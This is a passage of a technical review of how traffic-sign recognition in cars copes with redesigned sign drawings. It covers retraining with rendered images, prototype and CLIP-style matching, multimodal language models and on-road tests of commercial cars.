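Maletzky and colleagues found that the heatmaps of these classifiers hardly differed from those of the classifiers trained on one design. They suggest that the networks still use the same details but learn that different patterns can belong to the same class. If so, a network mostly learns a second set of patterns from a second design, and a third design can still match neither set. This would also fit the better results of Zhao and colleagues, whose models had trained on many more designs.

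### Choosing a classifier by location

A classifier for a single country has fewer sign designs to learn, and when that country redesigns its signs, the manufacturer has to retrain and retest only that classifier. Retraining a shared classifier on new Spanish signs could affect how the car reads German ones. Separate classifiers can also handle a design that means different things in two countries.

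The gain in accuracy is small, however, and it depends on choosing the right classifier. In the Austrian and German test, the Li-Wang classifiers trained on one design averaged 98.87% on that design, against 98.69% for the classifier trained on both. On the other country's signs they averaged only 82.99%. If the car uses the wrong classifier for a share $w$ of the signs, separate classifiers are better only as long as

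$$w<\frac{98.87-98.69}{98.87-82.99}\approx 0.011$$

or about one sign in 90. For ResNet the limit is about one in 280. Satellite positioning is normally good enough for this, but near a border the camera can pick up signs from both countries within seconds. The car could run both classifiers there, but it would then need a rule for when they disagree.

A redesign is a bigger problem for this approach, because while old and new signs stand on the same streets, a car's location doesn't determine which design it will encounter. Even a classifier built only for Spain has to recognize both.

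Location can still help a shared classifier. Suppose class $k$ makes up a share $\tau_k$ of the training images and $\pi_k$ of the signs in the country where the car is. The program can adjust the classifier's shares $p_k$ to

$$p'_k=\frac{p_k\,\pi_k/\tau_k}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi_j/\tau_j}$$

This rules out classes that don't exist in the country and makes rare ones less likely. It could correct some of the trailer signs read as "no animal-drawn vehicles", provided the classifier wasn't too confident in the wrong answer. But it would also lose some correct readings of rare signs. Maletzky and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

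A single model seems workable for finding signs in many countries. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chipmaker Qualcomm that missed 0.49% of the signs in recordings from more than 60 countries. It combines the camera with lidar, a laser sensor, because signs are flat, reflective panels almost everywhere. This similarity doesn't help identify which sign it is, because that depends on the drawing.

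### How well rendered training images work on photographs

The classifier trained on all three designs scored 98.30%, but both its training and test images were rendered. The result shows that a network can learn the three designs together. It doesn't show how well the classifier would recognize real signs, which it would need to do in a car.

Sielemann and colleagues still have the best result for training on rendered images alone, with 98.3% accuracy on real GTSRB signs. Their model made about 17 times as many mistakes as one trained on real images. Training on the older CATERED images gave far worse results, so a manufacturer has to measure how well its own rendered images work for training.

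Mixing real and rendered images works better than replacing one with the other. Besides training their support vector machine on real and on generated images, Horn and Houben tried a mixture in which generated images brought every class up to 1,110 examples. The test images were real:

| Training images | All classes | Warning signs | End-of-restriction signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 88.01% | 78.16% | 80.87% |
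| Generated, 5,000 per class | 84.70% | 79.54% | 90.71% |
| Real, topped up with generated | 89.75% | 83.16% | 86.34% |

Mixing real and generated images raised the overall score by 1.7 points and the score for warning signs by 5 points. Recognition of end-of-restriction signs, which had few real examples, was best with generated images alone.

A redesign is harder than this, because the new drawings have no real examples at all. Konushin, Faizov and Shakhuro (2021), in *Road images augmentation with synthetic traffic signs using neural networks*, studied the most similar case, new classes. Their Russian dataset has 205 classes, and 99 of these appear only in the test images. They used neural networks to blend official drawings into street photographs, and trained a classifier with and without the results. These are the figures for their most advanced blending method:

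| Training images | All test images | 99 classes with no real training images | 106 classes with real training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 88.87% | 0% | 94.88% |
| Rendered only | 69.94% | 69.42% | 69.97% |
| Real and rendered | 92.82% | 69.67% | 94.39% |

Retraining with rendered images raised accuracy on the new classes from 0 to about 70% and lowered it on the others by half a percentage point. This is useful, but far from good enough for a car. When each new class counts equally, the average is 60.3%, because the model did better on the more common ones.

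The real photographs raised accuracy by 24 points for the classes they showed but by only 0.25 points for the new ones. They helped more with an older, poorer rendering method, raising accuracy on the new classes from 43.9% to 53.8%. The quality of the rendered images therefore seems to limit how well a classifier can read signs it has never seen in a photograph.

It's not obvious why this result is so much worse than the 98.3% for German signs. The Russian test has almost five times as many classes, and its renderings may be less realistic. Neither experiment covers a redrawn class, where the manufacturer has real photographs of only the old drawing. Those photographs could help by showing what the rest of the sign looks like, or they could bias the classifier toward the old pictogram.

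Newer image generators are better at matching the light and blur of a photograph. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*, used one to replace signs in Chinese street photographs, and trained a detector to find and name signs. They report that the generated signs raised a score for 19 rare classes by a factor of between 1.23 and 7.40, while the score for common classes fell slightly, from 0.966 to 0.963 on a scale from 0 to 1.

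The factor of 7.40 is less impressive than it sounds. It comes from a run with only a tenth of the real data, where the score rose from about 0.014 to 0.107. Pasting in signs did about as well in that run, scoring 0.111. The score also treats the 19 rare classes as one, so it doesn't penalize confusing one with another. The average of the separate class scores is more relevant to a redesign. With all the real data, the generated signs beat the best pasted ones by 0.122 on that measure, and they helped most with complicated symbols.

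The generator had also learned from 1.67 million real signs, and Li and colleagues chose the test classes from those it could already draw, so their test doesn't show whether it can draw a new pictogram accurately. Even for familiar speed limits, text-recognition software read the intended number on only 91.1% of the generated signs. An image that shows 80 but is labeled 30 is worse for training than no image. The software's confidence averaged 0.33 for wrong readings and 0.99 for correct ones, so a manufacturer could use it to discard most of the bad images.

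### Side effects on other classes

Training on rendered images of one sign can also lower accuracy on others. When Horn and Houben replaced the 210 real training images of "no trucks" with 5,000 generated ones, total accuracy fell only from 88.01% to 87.73%, but accuracy fell from 84.85% to 63.64% on the sign that ends an overtaking ban and from 99.58% to 93.33% on "no overtaking".

The larger of these two drops is less certain. The percentages fit 33 test images for the end of the overtaking ban, with 28 classified correctly before the change and 21 after it. Both versions classified the same images, so only the images on which they disagree help show whether the change had an effect. If it had none, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of seven disagreements all being for the worse would be $2^{-7}$, or 0.8%. Among 43 classes, one such result could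 be due to chance. "No overtaking" seems to have had 240 test images, with 239 classified correctly before the change and 224 after it. A drop that large would occur by chance less than once in several thousand tests, if the images are independent.

Horn and Houben attribute the losses to the large number of added images, which made the classes less balanced. This is probably part of the reason, since the losses grew with the number of images. But accuracy on the sign for the end of the overtaking ban had already fallen to 72.73% when they replaced the 210 real images with just 210 generated ones. Keeping the number of images equal is therefore sensible, but the other classes still need checking.

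### Training for overall shape

All these repairs need the new drawings. A classifier that relied less on small details might cope with a redesign without any retraining, and Maletzky and colleagues suggest two ways to get there. One is to pass every image through a smoothing filter that removes fine detail, both in training and in use. The other is adversarial training, which alters each training image slightly in the way that does most harm and then trains on the altered version:

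$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ -\log p_y(x+\delta;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of that change. The researchers left both ideas for future work, and nobody seems to have tested either on an unseen sign design since.

Research on ordinary photographs gives some reason for hope. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape than ordinary ones and do better on silhouettes, the form most pictograms take. But *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that, among many networks, those relying more on shape tended to be less accurate on ordinary test images. Reliance on shape also didn't explain which networks stayed accurate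 on damaged images, though it may help with pictures that lack the textures of photographs.

If shape turns out to matter, there may be a better way to teach it than adversarial training, which is slow. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), networks trained on images that imitate the development of a child's eyesight relied more on shape and took much less time to train.

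A more basic doubt is whether these studies' notion of "shape" applies to pictograms. The studies measure it by setting shape against texture, for instance with a picture that has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, but pictograms have almost no texture. A motorcycle without its rider has a different outline, and so does a truck of which only a small piece is visible, so a classifier that tracked outlines perfectly would detect both changes. Training for shape might help with thicker zebra stripes, but there is less reason to expect it to help with the worst failures.

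The Austrian and German test also provides some indirect evidence about smoothing, because coarsening an image removes fine detail much as a filter does. When the Li-Wang network was trained on current Austrian signs and tested on the new ones, its accuracy was 6 points higher with the second-coarsest images than with the sharpest. In the other four tests on unfamiliar designs, accuracy hardly changed or fell by 2 to 3 points, and on familiar designs it fell by 2.0 to 2.6 points. A gentler filter might do better, but these results aren't promising.

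Adversarial training could reduce accuracy on unaltered signs more. Shua and colleagues' classifiers, adversarially trained to resist faint changes, recognized only 87.8% of unaltered signs in the original design, with just seven classes to choose from. The researchers also trained classifiers on alternative pictograms. Running each of these classifiers on the others' pictograms would test the idea directly, and the researchers may already have everything they need to do it.

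### Updating the classifier and checking it

For now, the most defensible repair is to keep the old images and add rendered images of the new drawings. A manufacturer could proceed like this:

1. **Sort the signs.** List which signs are redrawn, new, abolished or unchanged. Keep the abolished classes until their panels are gone.
2. **Render old and new drawings alike.** If only the redrawn signs have rendered images, the classifier may learn to associate the rendered look with those classes. Konushin and colleagues rendered all 205 classes, including the 106 that had real photographs.
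3. **Check the rendered images.** Discard those with wrong numbers or deformed symbols. Switch off automatic mirroring for signs where left and right matter, as Li and colleagues did because three pairs of their classes are mirror images of each other.
4. **Train on everything together.** Include the real photographs of the old design and keep the classes reasonably balanced. Training only on the new drawings would leave nothing to stop the classifier from losing the old ones.
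5. **Compare the old and updated classifiers on the same test images.** Score each class separately for its old and its new drawing, and include the unchanged signs.
6. **Repeat the whole comparison after every correction.** Extra images that rescue one class can damage another.

The manufacturer should set the limits before step 5. It might require, for example, that no class loses more than two points on its old drawing and that every redrawn class reaches 95% on the new one. For one class with $n$ test images, let $b$ be the number that only the old classifier got right and $g$ the number that only the updated one got right. The change in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

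$$\Delta=\frac{g-b}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{g+b}}{n}$$

With 200 images and four disagreements, the standard error is one percentage point. That is barely precise enough to check a limit of two percentage points, so important signs need more images. When there are very few disagreements, the exact calculation used above for the overtaking signs is needed instead.

The check also has to cover signs from other classes that the model mistakes for the class being tested, such as "children" signs read as cyclist crossings. When an update adds new classes, such as Spain's scooter signs, the tester should count how many old signs the model now assigns to them.

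The manufacturer can test the classifier on real photographs of the old design from the start but has to use rendered images of the new one at first, so a pass on the new design is only provisional. As new panels go up, the manufacturer should photograph them, retest the classifier and add some of the pictures to the training set, keeping others for later tests. Photographs of the old design should stay in the training and test sets while old panels still stand, which in Spain could be longer than many of today's cars remain in use.

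## Comparing a sign with reference pictures or descriptions

Retraining a recogniser takes time and can make it less accurate on signs it already recognised. Some recognisers avoid most of these problems by comparing the camera's picture with a set of references instead of choosing from a list fixed during training. To add a new sign, a developer supplies its official drawing or a sentence describing it.

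To work, the comparison has to ignore some differences between a sign and its reference, such as the thickness of zebra stripes, but not others, such as the direction of an arrow. The methods tried so far are much better at ignoring stripe thickness than at detecting arrow direction.

### Finding the nearest official drawing

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Prototyping-Encoder*, trained a small network to turn photographs of signs back into official drawings. It works like this:

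1. An encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a code $z$ of 300 numbers.
2. A decoder turns the code into a picture, and training penalises any difference from the official drawing $t$ of that sign.
3. After training, the developer discards the decoder, runs every official drawing through the encoder and stores the codes.
4. The encoder then turns each new photograph into a code, and the drawing with the nearest code wins.

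Training minimises

$$-\log p(t\mid z)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right]$$

The first term is large when the decoded picture differs from the drawing. The second keeps the codes from scattering, so that similar pictures get similar codes. If $f$ is the encoder, $D$ the set of stored drawings and $c(d)$ the class of drawing $d$, the answer is

$$\hat y=c\left(\arg\min_{d\in D}\ \|f(x)-f(d)\|\right)$$

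where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. After a redesign, the old and new drawings can both stay in $D$ under the same class, so either kind of panel can find its match.

Kim and colleagues trained the network on 22 of the 43 GTSRB classes and tested it on photographs of the other 21, with all 43 drawings as possible answers. It got 83.8% right, against 53.3% for the best competing method. An ordinary classifier would have scored zero because it has no output for the new classes. After training on German signs, the network also recognised 71.8% of Chinese signs from 32 classes that the German set lacks.

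Most of the improvement came from using the drawing as the target. A network with the same architecture that learned to reproduce the photograph reached only 22% on the unseen German classes. Rotating and mirroring the training images also raised accuracy from 57.0% to 81.3%. Mirroring kept the labels correct because the researchers mirrored the drawing along with the photograph, so a left arrow became a correctly labelled right arrow.

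These scores are somewhat higher than a manufacturer with only a drawing of a new sign could expect. Kim and colleagues used other photographs of the 21 new classes for validation, and for the Chinese signs they reported the best accuracy reached on the test images. Both steps require photographs of the new signs.

When the decoder redrew signs from unseen classes, it got the red circle or triangle right and put the dark patches roughly where they belonged, but it got the details of the symbols wrong. A redesign changes exactly those details, but the method may still work because it only has to match the photograph's code to that of the new drawing. If the encoder represents a motorcycle without a rider as some sort of truck in both images, the two codes can still be closest to each other. Nobody seems to have tested this on redrawn signs, although the Austrian and German images would suit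 such a test.

### How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text, trained so that a picture and its own caption get similar codes. For a picture code $z$ and the text code $t_c$ of class $c$, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(z,t_c)=\frac{z\cdot t_c}{\|z\|\,\|t_c\|}$$

The program chooses the class with the highest score. The texts can be as simple as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and the program needs to encode them only once.

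Without training on signs, CLIP is far from able to recognize "no motorcycles" in every style. In the CRTS benchmark, with 46 classes, it averaged 19.6% over eight datasets without such training. If it could recognize signs in any style, a redesign would require no update, and a new class such as Spain's scooter signs would need only a one-sentence description. Training on signs improves CLIP's results greatly, but it can also erode the broad knowledge that made the model attractive.

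TSCLIP is an attempt to keep both. Zhao and colleagues wrote training texts that combine the class name and its traffic rule with a description of the sign's appearance, its surroundings and the image quality. After each pass through the training data, they also mixed some of CLIP's original weights $\theta_0$ back into the newly trained weights $\theta_{\text{train}}$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,\theta_0+(1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{train}},\qquad \beta=\frac{1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{2T}}{2\gamma}\left(1+\frac{L_{\text{train}}}{L_0}\right)$$

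Here $t$ is the number of the current pass, $T$ is the total number of passes, and $L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_0$ are the losses of the trained and original models. The best setting was $\gamma=5, which makes the fraction fall from 0.2 to 0.1 during training. Once the trained model's loss is small compared with the original's, $\beta$ is close to this fraction, so the share of original weights mixed back in shrinks towards a tenth by the last pass. With $\gamma=1$ the fraction starts at 1, which would discard the first pass entirely, and accuracy fell with that setting.

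These are the averages after training on Chinese and Slovenian signs:

| Model | Average accuracy on eight other datasets |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 51.9% |
| CLIP, ordinary training on signs | 72.3% |
| CLIP, original weights mixed in once at the end | 74.4% |
| TSCLIP | 77.0% |

Most of TSCLIP's advantage over ResNet50 comes from starting with CLIP. TSCLIP scores 4.7 points higher overall than ordinary training, with gains on all eight datasets, from 2.5 points for Germany to 6.5 for Iran.

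The descriptions contributed little to this. When Zhao and colleagues added the parts of their method one by one, the descriptions raised accuracy by 0.8 points and the repeated mixing raised it by another 2.3. Even the 0.8-point gain is doubtful, because repeating the experiment apparently changes the score by nearly as much. The baseline scored 73.75% in this comparison but 74.42% in the main results, supposedly under the same settings.

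### Descriptions help only if the model trained with them

Zhao and colleagues examined descriptions more closely in TS-1M, with 454 classes and three models. CLIP chooses the best-matching text. BLIP shortlists 50 texts by a similar score and then compares each with the picture in more detail. LLaVA writes out the name of the sign. "Descriptions" in the table means the class name plus a typical scene and the traffic rule:

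| Training and test texts | CLIP | BLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on signs, names only | 6.6% | 14.3% | 10.6% |
| No training on signs, descriptions | 9.7% | 17.5% | 17.2% |
| Trained with names, tested with names | 95.5% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Trained with names, tested with descriptions | 67.4% | 66.4% | 83.7% |
| Trained and tested with descriptions | 95.8% | 94.8% | 97.0% |

Training on signs, with or without descriptions, raises the scores from below 20% to above 94%. Between the third and last rows, which give the fair comparison for the descriptions, CLIP and BLIP gain 0.3 points and LLaVA gains 2.9. LLaVA's gain is substantial, halving the errors and raising macro recall from 86.8% to 92.7%. CLIP's gain may not be real, because its score with names alone is 95.3% in the benchmark's main results, 0.2 points lower than in this table.

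Adding descriptions only at test time cost CLIP and BLIP 28 points. Zhao and colleagues put this down to sensitivity to a change of text between training and use. For CLIP, part of the mechanism is probably that descriptions have a lot in common. Many mention roads, drivers and vehicles, which makes the text codes more alike. Suppose the codes for two class names are at right angles and have length 1, so their similarity is 0. If the descriptions add the same component of length $s$ to both, at right angles to each, the similarity becomes

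$$\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}$$

or 0.5 for $s=1$ and 0.8 for $s=2$. The texts now differ much less from one another, and a small error in the picture's code can change the winner. A model trained with descriptions can learn to disregard the common part.

This weakens the main selling point of such models, which is that someone can update them by editing text. A developer who rewrites the descriptions after training has to test every class again. Adding one new class in the same wording as the others is a much smaller change and may well be harmless, but the experiment didn't include that case. It also used test images from the same sources as the training images, so it doesn't show whether descriptions help with an unseen design. (A redesign changes neither the scene nor the rule, only the drawing.)

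### Describing the official drawings

Newer multimodal models can write the descriptions themselves. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe the shape, colours and composition of each official drawing. For pairs of signs that experts judged similar, the model also described the differences. When a street picture was available, it described the scene and listed ten likely answers. It then used these notes to identify the sign, without training on sign photographs.

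| Test signs | CLIP, no training on signs | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with drawing descriptions | GPT-4o with all notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 24% | 89% | 92% | 93% |
| Belgium | 20% | 83% | 86% | 88% |
| China | 29% | 74% | 93% | 97% |
| Sapporo, Japan | 27% | 57% | 86% | 89% |
| Yokohama, Japan | 14% | 49% | 82% | 85% |

Most of the improvement comes from the descriptions of the drawings. This is useful for redesigns, because a government publishes the drawings before the signs go up. The method also transfers between countries much better than matching image features directly. One image-only method in the same comparison recognized 75% of the German signs and 27% of the Chinese ones.

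The large gains in Japan come partly from the labels. The Japanese classes have names such as "Crosswalk A", "Crosswalk B" and "No turns 3", which nobody could tell apart without seeing the drawings. GPT-4o's training data may also have included the public German photographs, whereas the Japanese collections are private. Gan and colleagues used random subsets of the German, Belgian and Chinese images, and all the pictures were taken on sunny days.

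*SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) stores descriptions of signs in a searchable database. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash described each of Ohio's 303 regulatory signs, and another model turned the descriptions into codes. For a new picture, the system retrieves the five most similar descriptions and a language model picks one. To include a redesigned sign, an operator adds an entry for it to the database.

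On 181 signs photographed from a car, the correct sign was among the five candidates 96.5% of the time, but the final answer was right only 82.5% of the time. The system got 95.6% of the official drawings right, but this is weaker evidence because the database describes those same drawings. The distance to the nearest entry clearly separated regulatory signs from other objects, so a distance limit could let the system answer "none of these", which a basic classifier cannot do.

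Zhu and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 to recognise the drawings directly, and both scored below 10%. The system answers with official codes such as R2-1. If the direct test also asked for codes, it mostly measured whether the models had memorised Ohio's numbering.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The three models in the TS-1M experiment are old, and a newer model does much better than one of them on a more recent benchmark. The benchmark in *Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about small details in traffic pictures, which come from Chinese and American datasets and the researchers' own collection. Without training on the benchmark, LLaVA-1.5, the version used in TS-1M, scored 41.9% on the sign questions, and Qwen3-VL, a newer and smaller model, scored 86.8%. After training, they scored 73.0% and 94.1%. Guessing gives 25%, so these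 percentages aren't comparable with scores on 454 classes, but they do show a real difference between the two models.

*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested nine models on 5,053 driving questions from China, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, India and the United States, without telling the models which country each question came from. For the open models, accuracy on the same kind of task varied by tens of points between countries. Ma and colleagues attribute most of the errors to missing knowledge of local rules rather than to misreading the scene. Giving the models the relevant rule helped a lot, but giving them a wrong one sharply reduced accuracy. The questions also cover turns, pedestrians and licence plates, so the differences between countries are only weak evidence of how sign drawings affect accuracy.

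Some studies report results by sign type, but usually for one country or a mixed collection. Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, 2025) put 220 American signs into a driving simulator and found that multimodal models had trouble with sign variations. On those simulated signs, a model from *Traffic-MLLM* (2025) scored 75.7% on regulatory signs, 74.8% on warnings, 72.1% on guide signs and 70.6% on temporary ones.

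*SignReasoner* (2026) tested models on describing complicated signs, without training them for the task. The counts below are reconstructed from its percentages, which fit a test of 172 signs:

| Type of sign | Signs | InternVL3, small version | InternVL3, large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 103 | 55 correct | 77 correct |
| Direction | 34 | 19 correct | 19 correct |
| Notice | 21 | 12 correct | 13 correct |
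| Construction | 14 | 7 correct | 8 correct |

The large version has almost ten times as many weights as the small one. It correctly described 22 more lane signs but no more direction signs.

None of these tests reports accuracy for each sign class in several countries, and nobody seems to have published such figures for the strongest models of late 2026, which may do far better than GPT-4o.

### Arrows, digits and near-identical signs

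A verbal description can still match a sign after a redesign because it leaves out the drawing style. "A person on a zebra crossing" fits both the Austrian sign with thin stripes and the one with bold stripes. But a description may also leave out a small detail that distinguishes two signs, which makes them hard to tell apart.

GPT-4o's errors without notes were mostly of this kind. For example, it mistook a double bend for a single bend to the right, a Japanese sign that permits only going straight or turning right for a "no turns" sign, and the end of a speed limit for a speed limit. The notes corrected these errors. Writing down the differences between similar signs alone raised accuracy on the Chinese signs from 74% to 92%, but on the Yokohama signs only from 49% to 58%. This method also depends on experts finding the similar pairs, and the Austrian and German test showed that people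 can't easily predict which pairs a recogniser will confuse. It would be safer to run the recogniser on all the new drawings first and write comparisons for any pairs it barely distinguishes.

Zhu and colleagues replaced numbers with phrases such as "two-digit number" so that one entry covers every speed limit. The system can then identify a speed limit sign, but it does not distinguish 30 from 80, so a separate component has to read the number.

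Small details can also get lost before the comparison. *Beyond Scene Priors* finds that models give too much weight to the background in street pictures. Strengthening the parts of the image most relevant to the question, along with other changes to training, raised accuracy on the sign questions from 94.1% to 97.4%. Cropping the sign first, as Gan and colleagues did, removes much of this problem but can't restore detail that the camera didn't capture. Their system still misread one blurred "road closed to pedestrians" sign as a crosswalk.

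### The cost of running such models in a car

Zhao and colleagues measured speed on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card, and training time on four data-centre processors:

| Model | Weights | Signs per second | Training time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 26 million | 434 | 0.09 hours |
| CLIP | 150 million | 294 | 0.15 hours |
| BLIP | 224 million | 122 | 5.97 hours |
| LLaVA | 7,063 million | 8 | 11.89 hours |

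CLIP is practical by this measure, and a car could store the text codes and run only the picture encoder. LLaVA is more accurate but takes much longer to train and run. Its 20 training passes take about ten days, against three hours for CLIP. It processes 8 signs per second on a desktop card, so it would probably be too slow on a weaker processor in a car that has several signs in view.

The systems that use commercial models are even slower. Gan and colleagues' method takes 1.2 seconds per sign with GPT-4o, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 33 metres. SignRAG averages 4.0 seconds (111 metres), and its slowest answer took 32 seconds (almost 900 metres). Both also need a connection to a remote server.

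Zhu and colleagues consider their system impractical for real-time use and recommend it for processing recordings afterwards. A car manufacturer could use it this way when signs are redesigned. Test cars could photograph the new signs, a large model could sort the photographs by class overnight, and the manufacturer could use the labelled photographs to retrain the small classifier in the car. People would still have to check arrows, numbers and other easily confused signs, because the small classifier would otherwise learn the large model's mistakes as correct labels.

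## Testing finished cars and meeting official requirements

Someone testing a finished car rather than a classifier can usually see only what appears on the instrument panel. A wrong speed limit there may come from the classifier, the detector, the map or the rules for what to display. Published car tests and the European requirements mostly concern speed limits, so they hardly cover the signs that had the worst results in the Austrian and German test.

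### From the classifier to the display

The car has to find a sign before it can classify it. If the detector finds 95% of signs and the classifier classifies 98% of those correctly, the car recognizes only about 93% of all signs correctly.

The car then combines its answers from many video frames, because the same sign stays in view for a second or more. Suppose the classifier is right in each frame with probability $p$, the frames are independent, and the car goes with the majority of five frames. The chance of a correct result is

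$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If a classifier reads each frame correctly with probability $p$, and frames are independent, a majority vote over five frames is correct 94% of the time for $p=0.8$ but 16% for $p=0.3$. Voting therefore helps with signs the classifier usually reads correctly and hurts with signs it usually misreads. Real frames aren't independent, though, since they all show the same drawing. Combining them helps against brief blur or glare, but probably not much against an unfamiliar pictogram.

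Many cars also use map data. The MG ZS Hybrid, for example, combines speed limits from a map with camera readings, according to Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for consumers. A current map can let a car show the correct limit even if its classifier can't recognize the sign, but an outdated map may override a correct camera reading.

In the last step, display, some cars show only speed limits, while others also show overtaking bans or a few warnings. If nothing appears, the car may have missed the sign, rejected an uncertain result or recognized a sign that it never displays. Manufacturers rarely disclose how their systems work, so a tester has to infer the reason from the pattern of errors.

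### Seventeen cars on a campus road in Zagreb

*Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (Babić et al., 2021) reports tests of 17 cars from 14 brands. Twelve were built in 2020 and the others between 2014 and 2019, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers put up seven new signs along a campus road: speed limits of 50, 60, 90 and 100 km/h and three overtaking bans. Each car drove past the signs once in each of nine scenarios, in sunny weather, while a researcher noted what the display showed, giving 1,071 possible readings (7 × 9 × 17).

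In the first scenario the signs were unaltered. In the others, the researchers covered parts of them with paper or graffiti:

| Change to the signs | Correct | Wrong | Not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.11% | 5.04% | 21.85% |
| Black border instead of red | 58.82% | 5.04% | 36.13% |
| Small changes to the symbols, first version | 20.17% | 26.89% | 52.94% |
| Small changes to the symbols, second version | 4.20% | 14.29% | 81.51% |
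| Last digit or cars covered in white, or cars mirrored | 33.61% | 3.36% | 63.03% |

The paper reports that the cars missed 21.58% of the unaltered signs, but its car-by-car results show 26 of 119, which is 21.85%. In the remaining four scenarios, with half of each sign covered or graffiti over the symbols, the cars missed 98 to 100% of the signs. Over all nine scenarios they read 21.20% correctly, but this figure mostly reflects how many signs the researchers had covered up.

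The 73% for unaltered signs understates how well the cars performed. Seven of them displayed none of the three overtaking bans, probably because they weren't designed to show that sign, and this accounts for 21 of the 26 missed readings. On speed limits alone, the cars got 58 of 68 readings right, or 85%. All six wrong readings were on the 90 and 100 signs, and at least one car displayed 30 instead of 90.

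The averages also don't show how much the black border's effect varied between cars. Four cars together read 19 unaltered signs correctly, but none with the black border. Results for each of the other 13 cars barely changed, and their combined total went from 68 correct readings to 70.

Since those four cars displayed nothing, the detector probably missed the signs, although a system could also reject black borders on purpose because they aren't valid on Croatian speed limit signs. Either way, this is a good reason to test whole cars, not just cropped images, when a redesign changes the border.

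The changes to the symbols are harder to interpret. In one case, black paper made a 60 look like an 80. No car displayed 60, and nine displayed a wrong limit. But a driver might well read 80 too, whereas an official redesign keeps the message clear to people, so this result provides little evidence of how cars would handle one. Covering half a sign resembles a redesign even less.

The size of the effect also varied greatly between signs. With the first version of the small changes, 14 of 17 cars still read the 50 sign correctly, but only one read the 90 sign correctly. Babić and colleagues did not publish a separate result for the change most like a real redesign, which mirrored the pair of cars on one overtaking ban.

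### Thatcham Research's tests in 2026

Thatcham Research, a British research centre for motor insurers, tested speed-limit displays in three more recent cars under real driving conditions. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports the share of the distance for which the best and worst cars each displayed the correct limit, and the share of events (places where the limit changes) that each handled correctly.

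| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Worst of three | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The scores differ because a distance score gives most weight to limits that apply for a long way. The worst car was wrong for 8.7% of the distance but at 25.7% of the events. If each wrong limit stayed on display until the next change, the average wrong stretch was

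$$\frac{0.087}{0.257}\approx 0.34$$

or about a third as long as the average stretch. For the best car, it was about a sixth as long. Either the errors were mostly on short stretches or the cars corrected themselves before the next change.

*In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* (Hyde, 2026) identifies the MG ZS as the car that was wrong one time in four. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Euro NCAP had earlier described the speed assistance in the 2024 MG ZS as "adequate". An adequate rating evidently doesn't rule out frequent errors when the limit changes.

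All three cars displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. A map of British speed limits shouldn't contain these, so they probably came from the camera. The classifier may have misread a number, or it may have correctly read a 10 mph sign at the entrance to a private car park. A Thatcham engineer recommends filtering out limits that a country doesn't use. This would remove these readings, but not a 30 misread as 50.

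None of this measures the effect of redesigning a sign. The published scores combine all types of speed-limit sign and don't separate camera errors from map errors. Autocar reports that Thatcham calls for better cameras and maps, and better ways of combining them.

### Telling a bad drawing from a bad map

Other on-road tests leave the same question open. Babić and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, drove five cars and found problems with electronic signs, maintenance and placement as well as sign design.

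Euro NCAP's 2018 tests compared types of speed limit. ETSC's *Updated Euro NCAP tests reveal advances in traffic sign recognition technology* reports that most of the cars could read the extra panel for rain and check it against the use of the windscreen wipers. Systems with both a camera and a map could also handle most limits that applied only at certain times, in exit lanes or to certain types of vehicle. These tests show which rules a car can apply, but they don't compare different designs of the same sign.

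In September 2026, a Belgian road-safety group reported that Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misread speed limits, according to *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026). The system also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal. If a national sign marks such a street, the car may have missed the sign, had no class for it, or recognized it and tried to overtake anyway. The car's behaviour alone doesn't show which of these happened.

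No on-road study seems to have published results for each sign in several countries. Even without access to the software, though, a tester can learn a lot from where the errors occur:

| What the tester observes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The car is wrong at one place but reads the same drawing correctly elsewhere | The map or the position of the sign |
| The wrong limit appears even after someone has covered the sign | The map |
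| The limit shown belongs to an exit lane or a car park | The position of the sign |
| The car reads the old drawing but misreads the new one at the same place | The drawing |
| The car displays neither the old nor the new drawing | The car may not show this type of sign |

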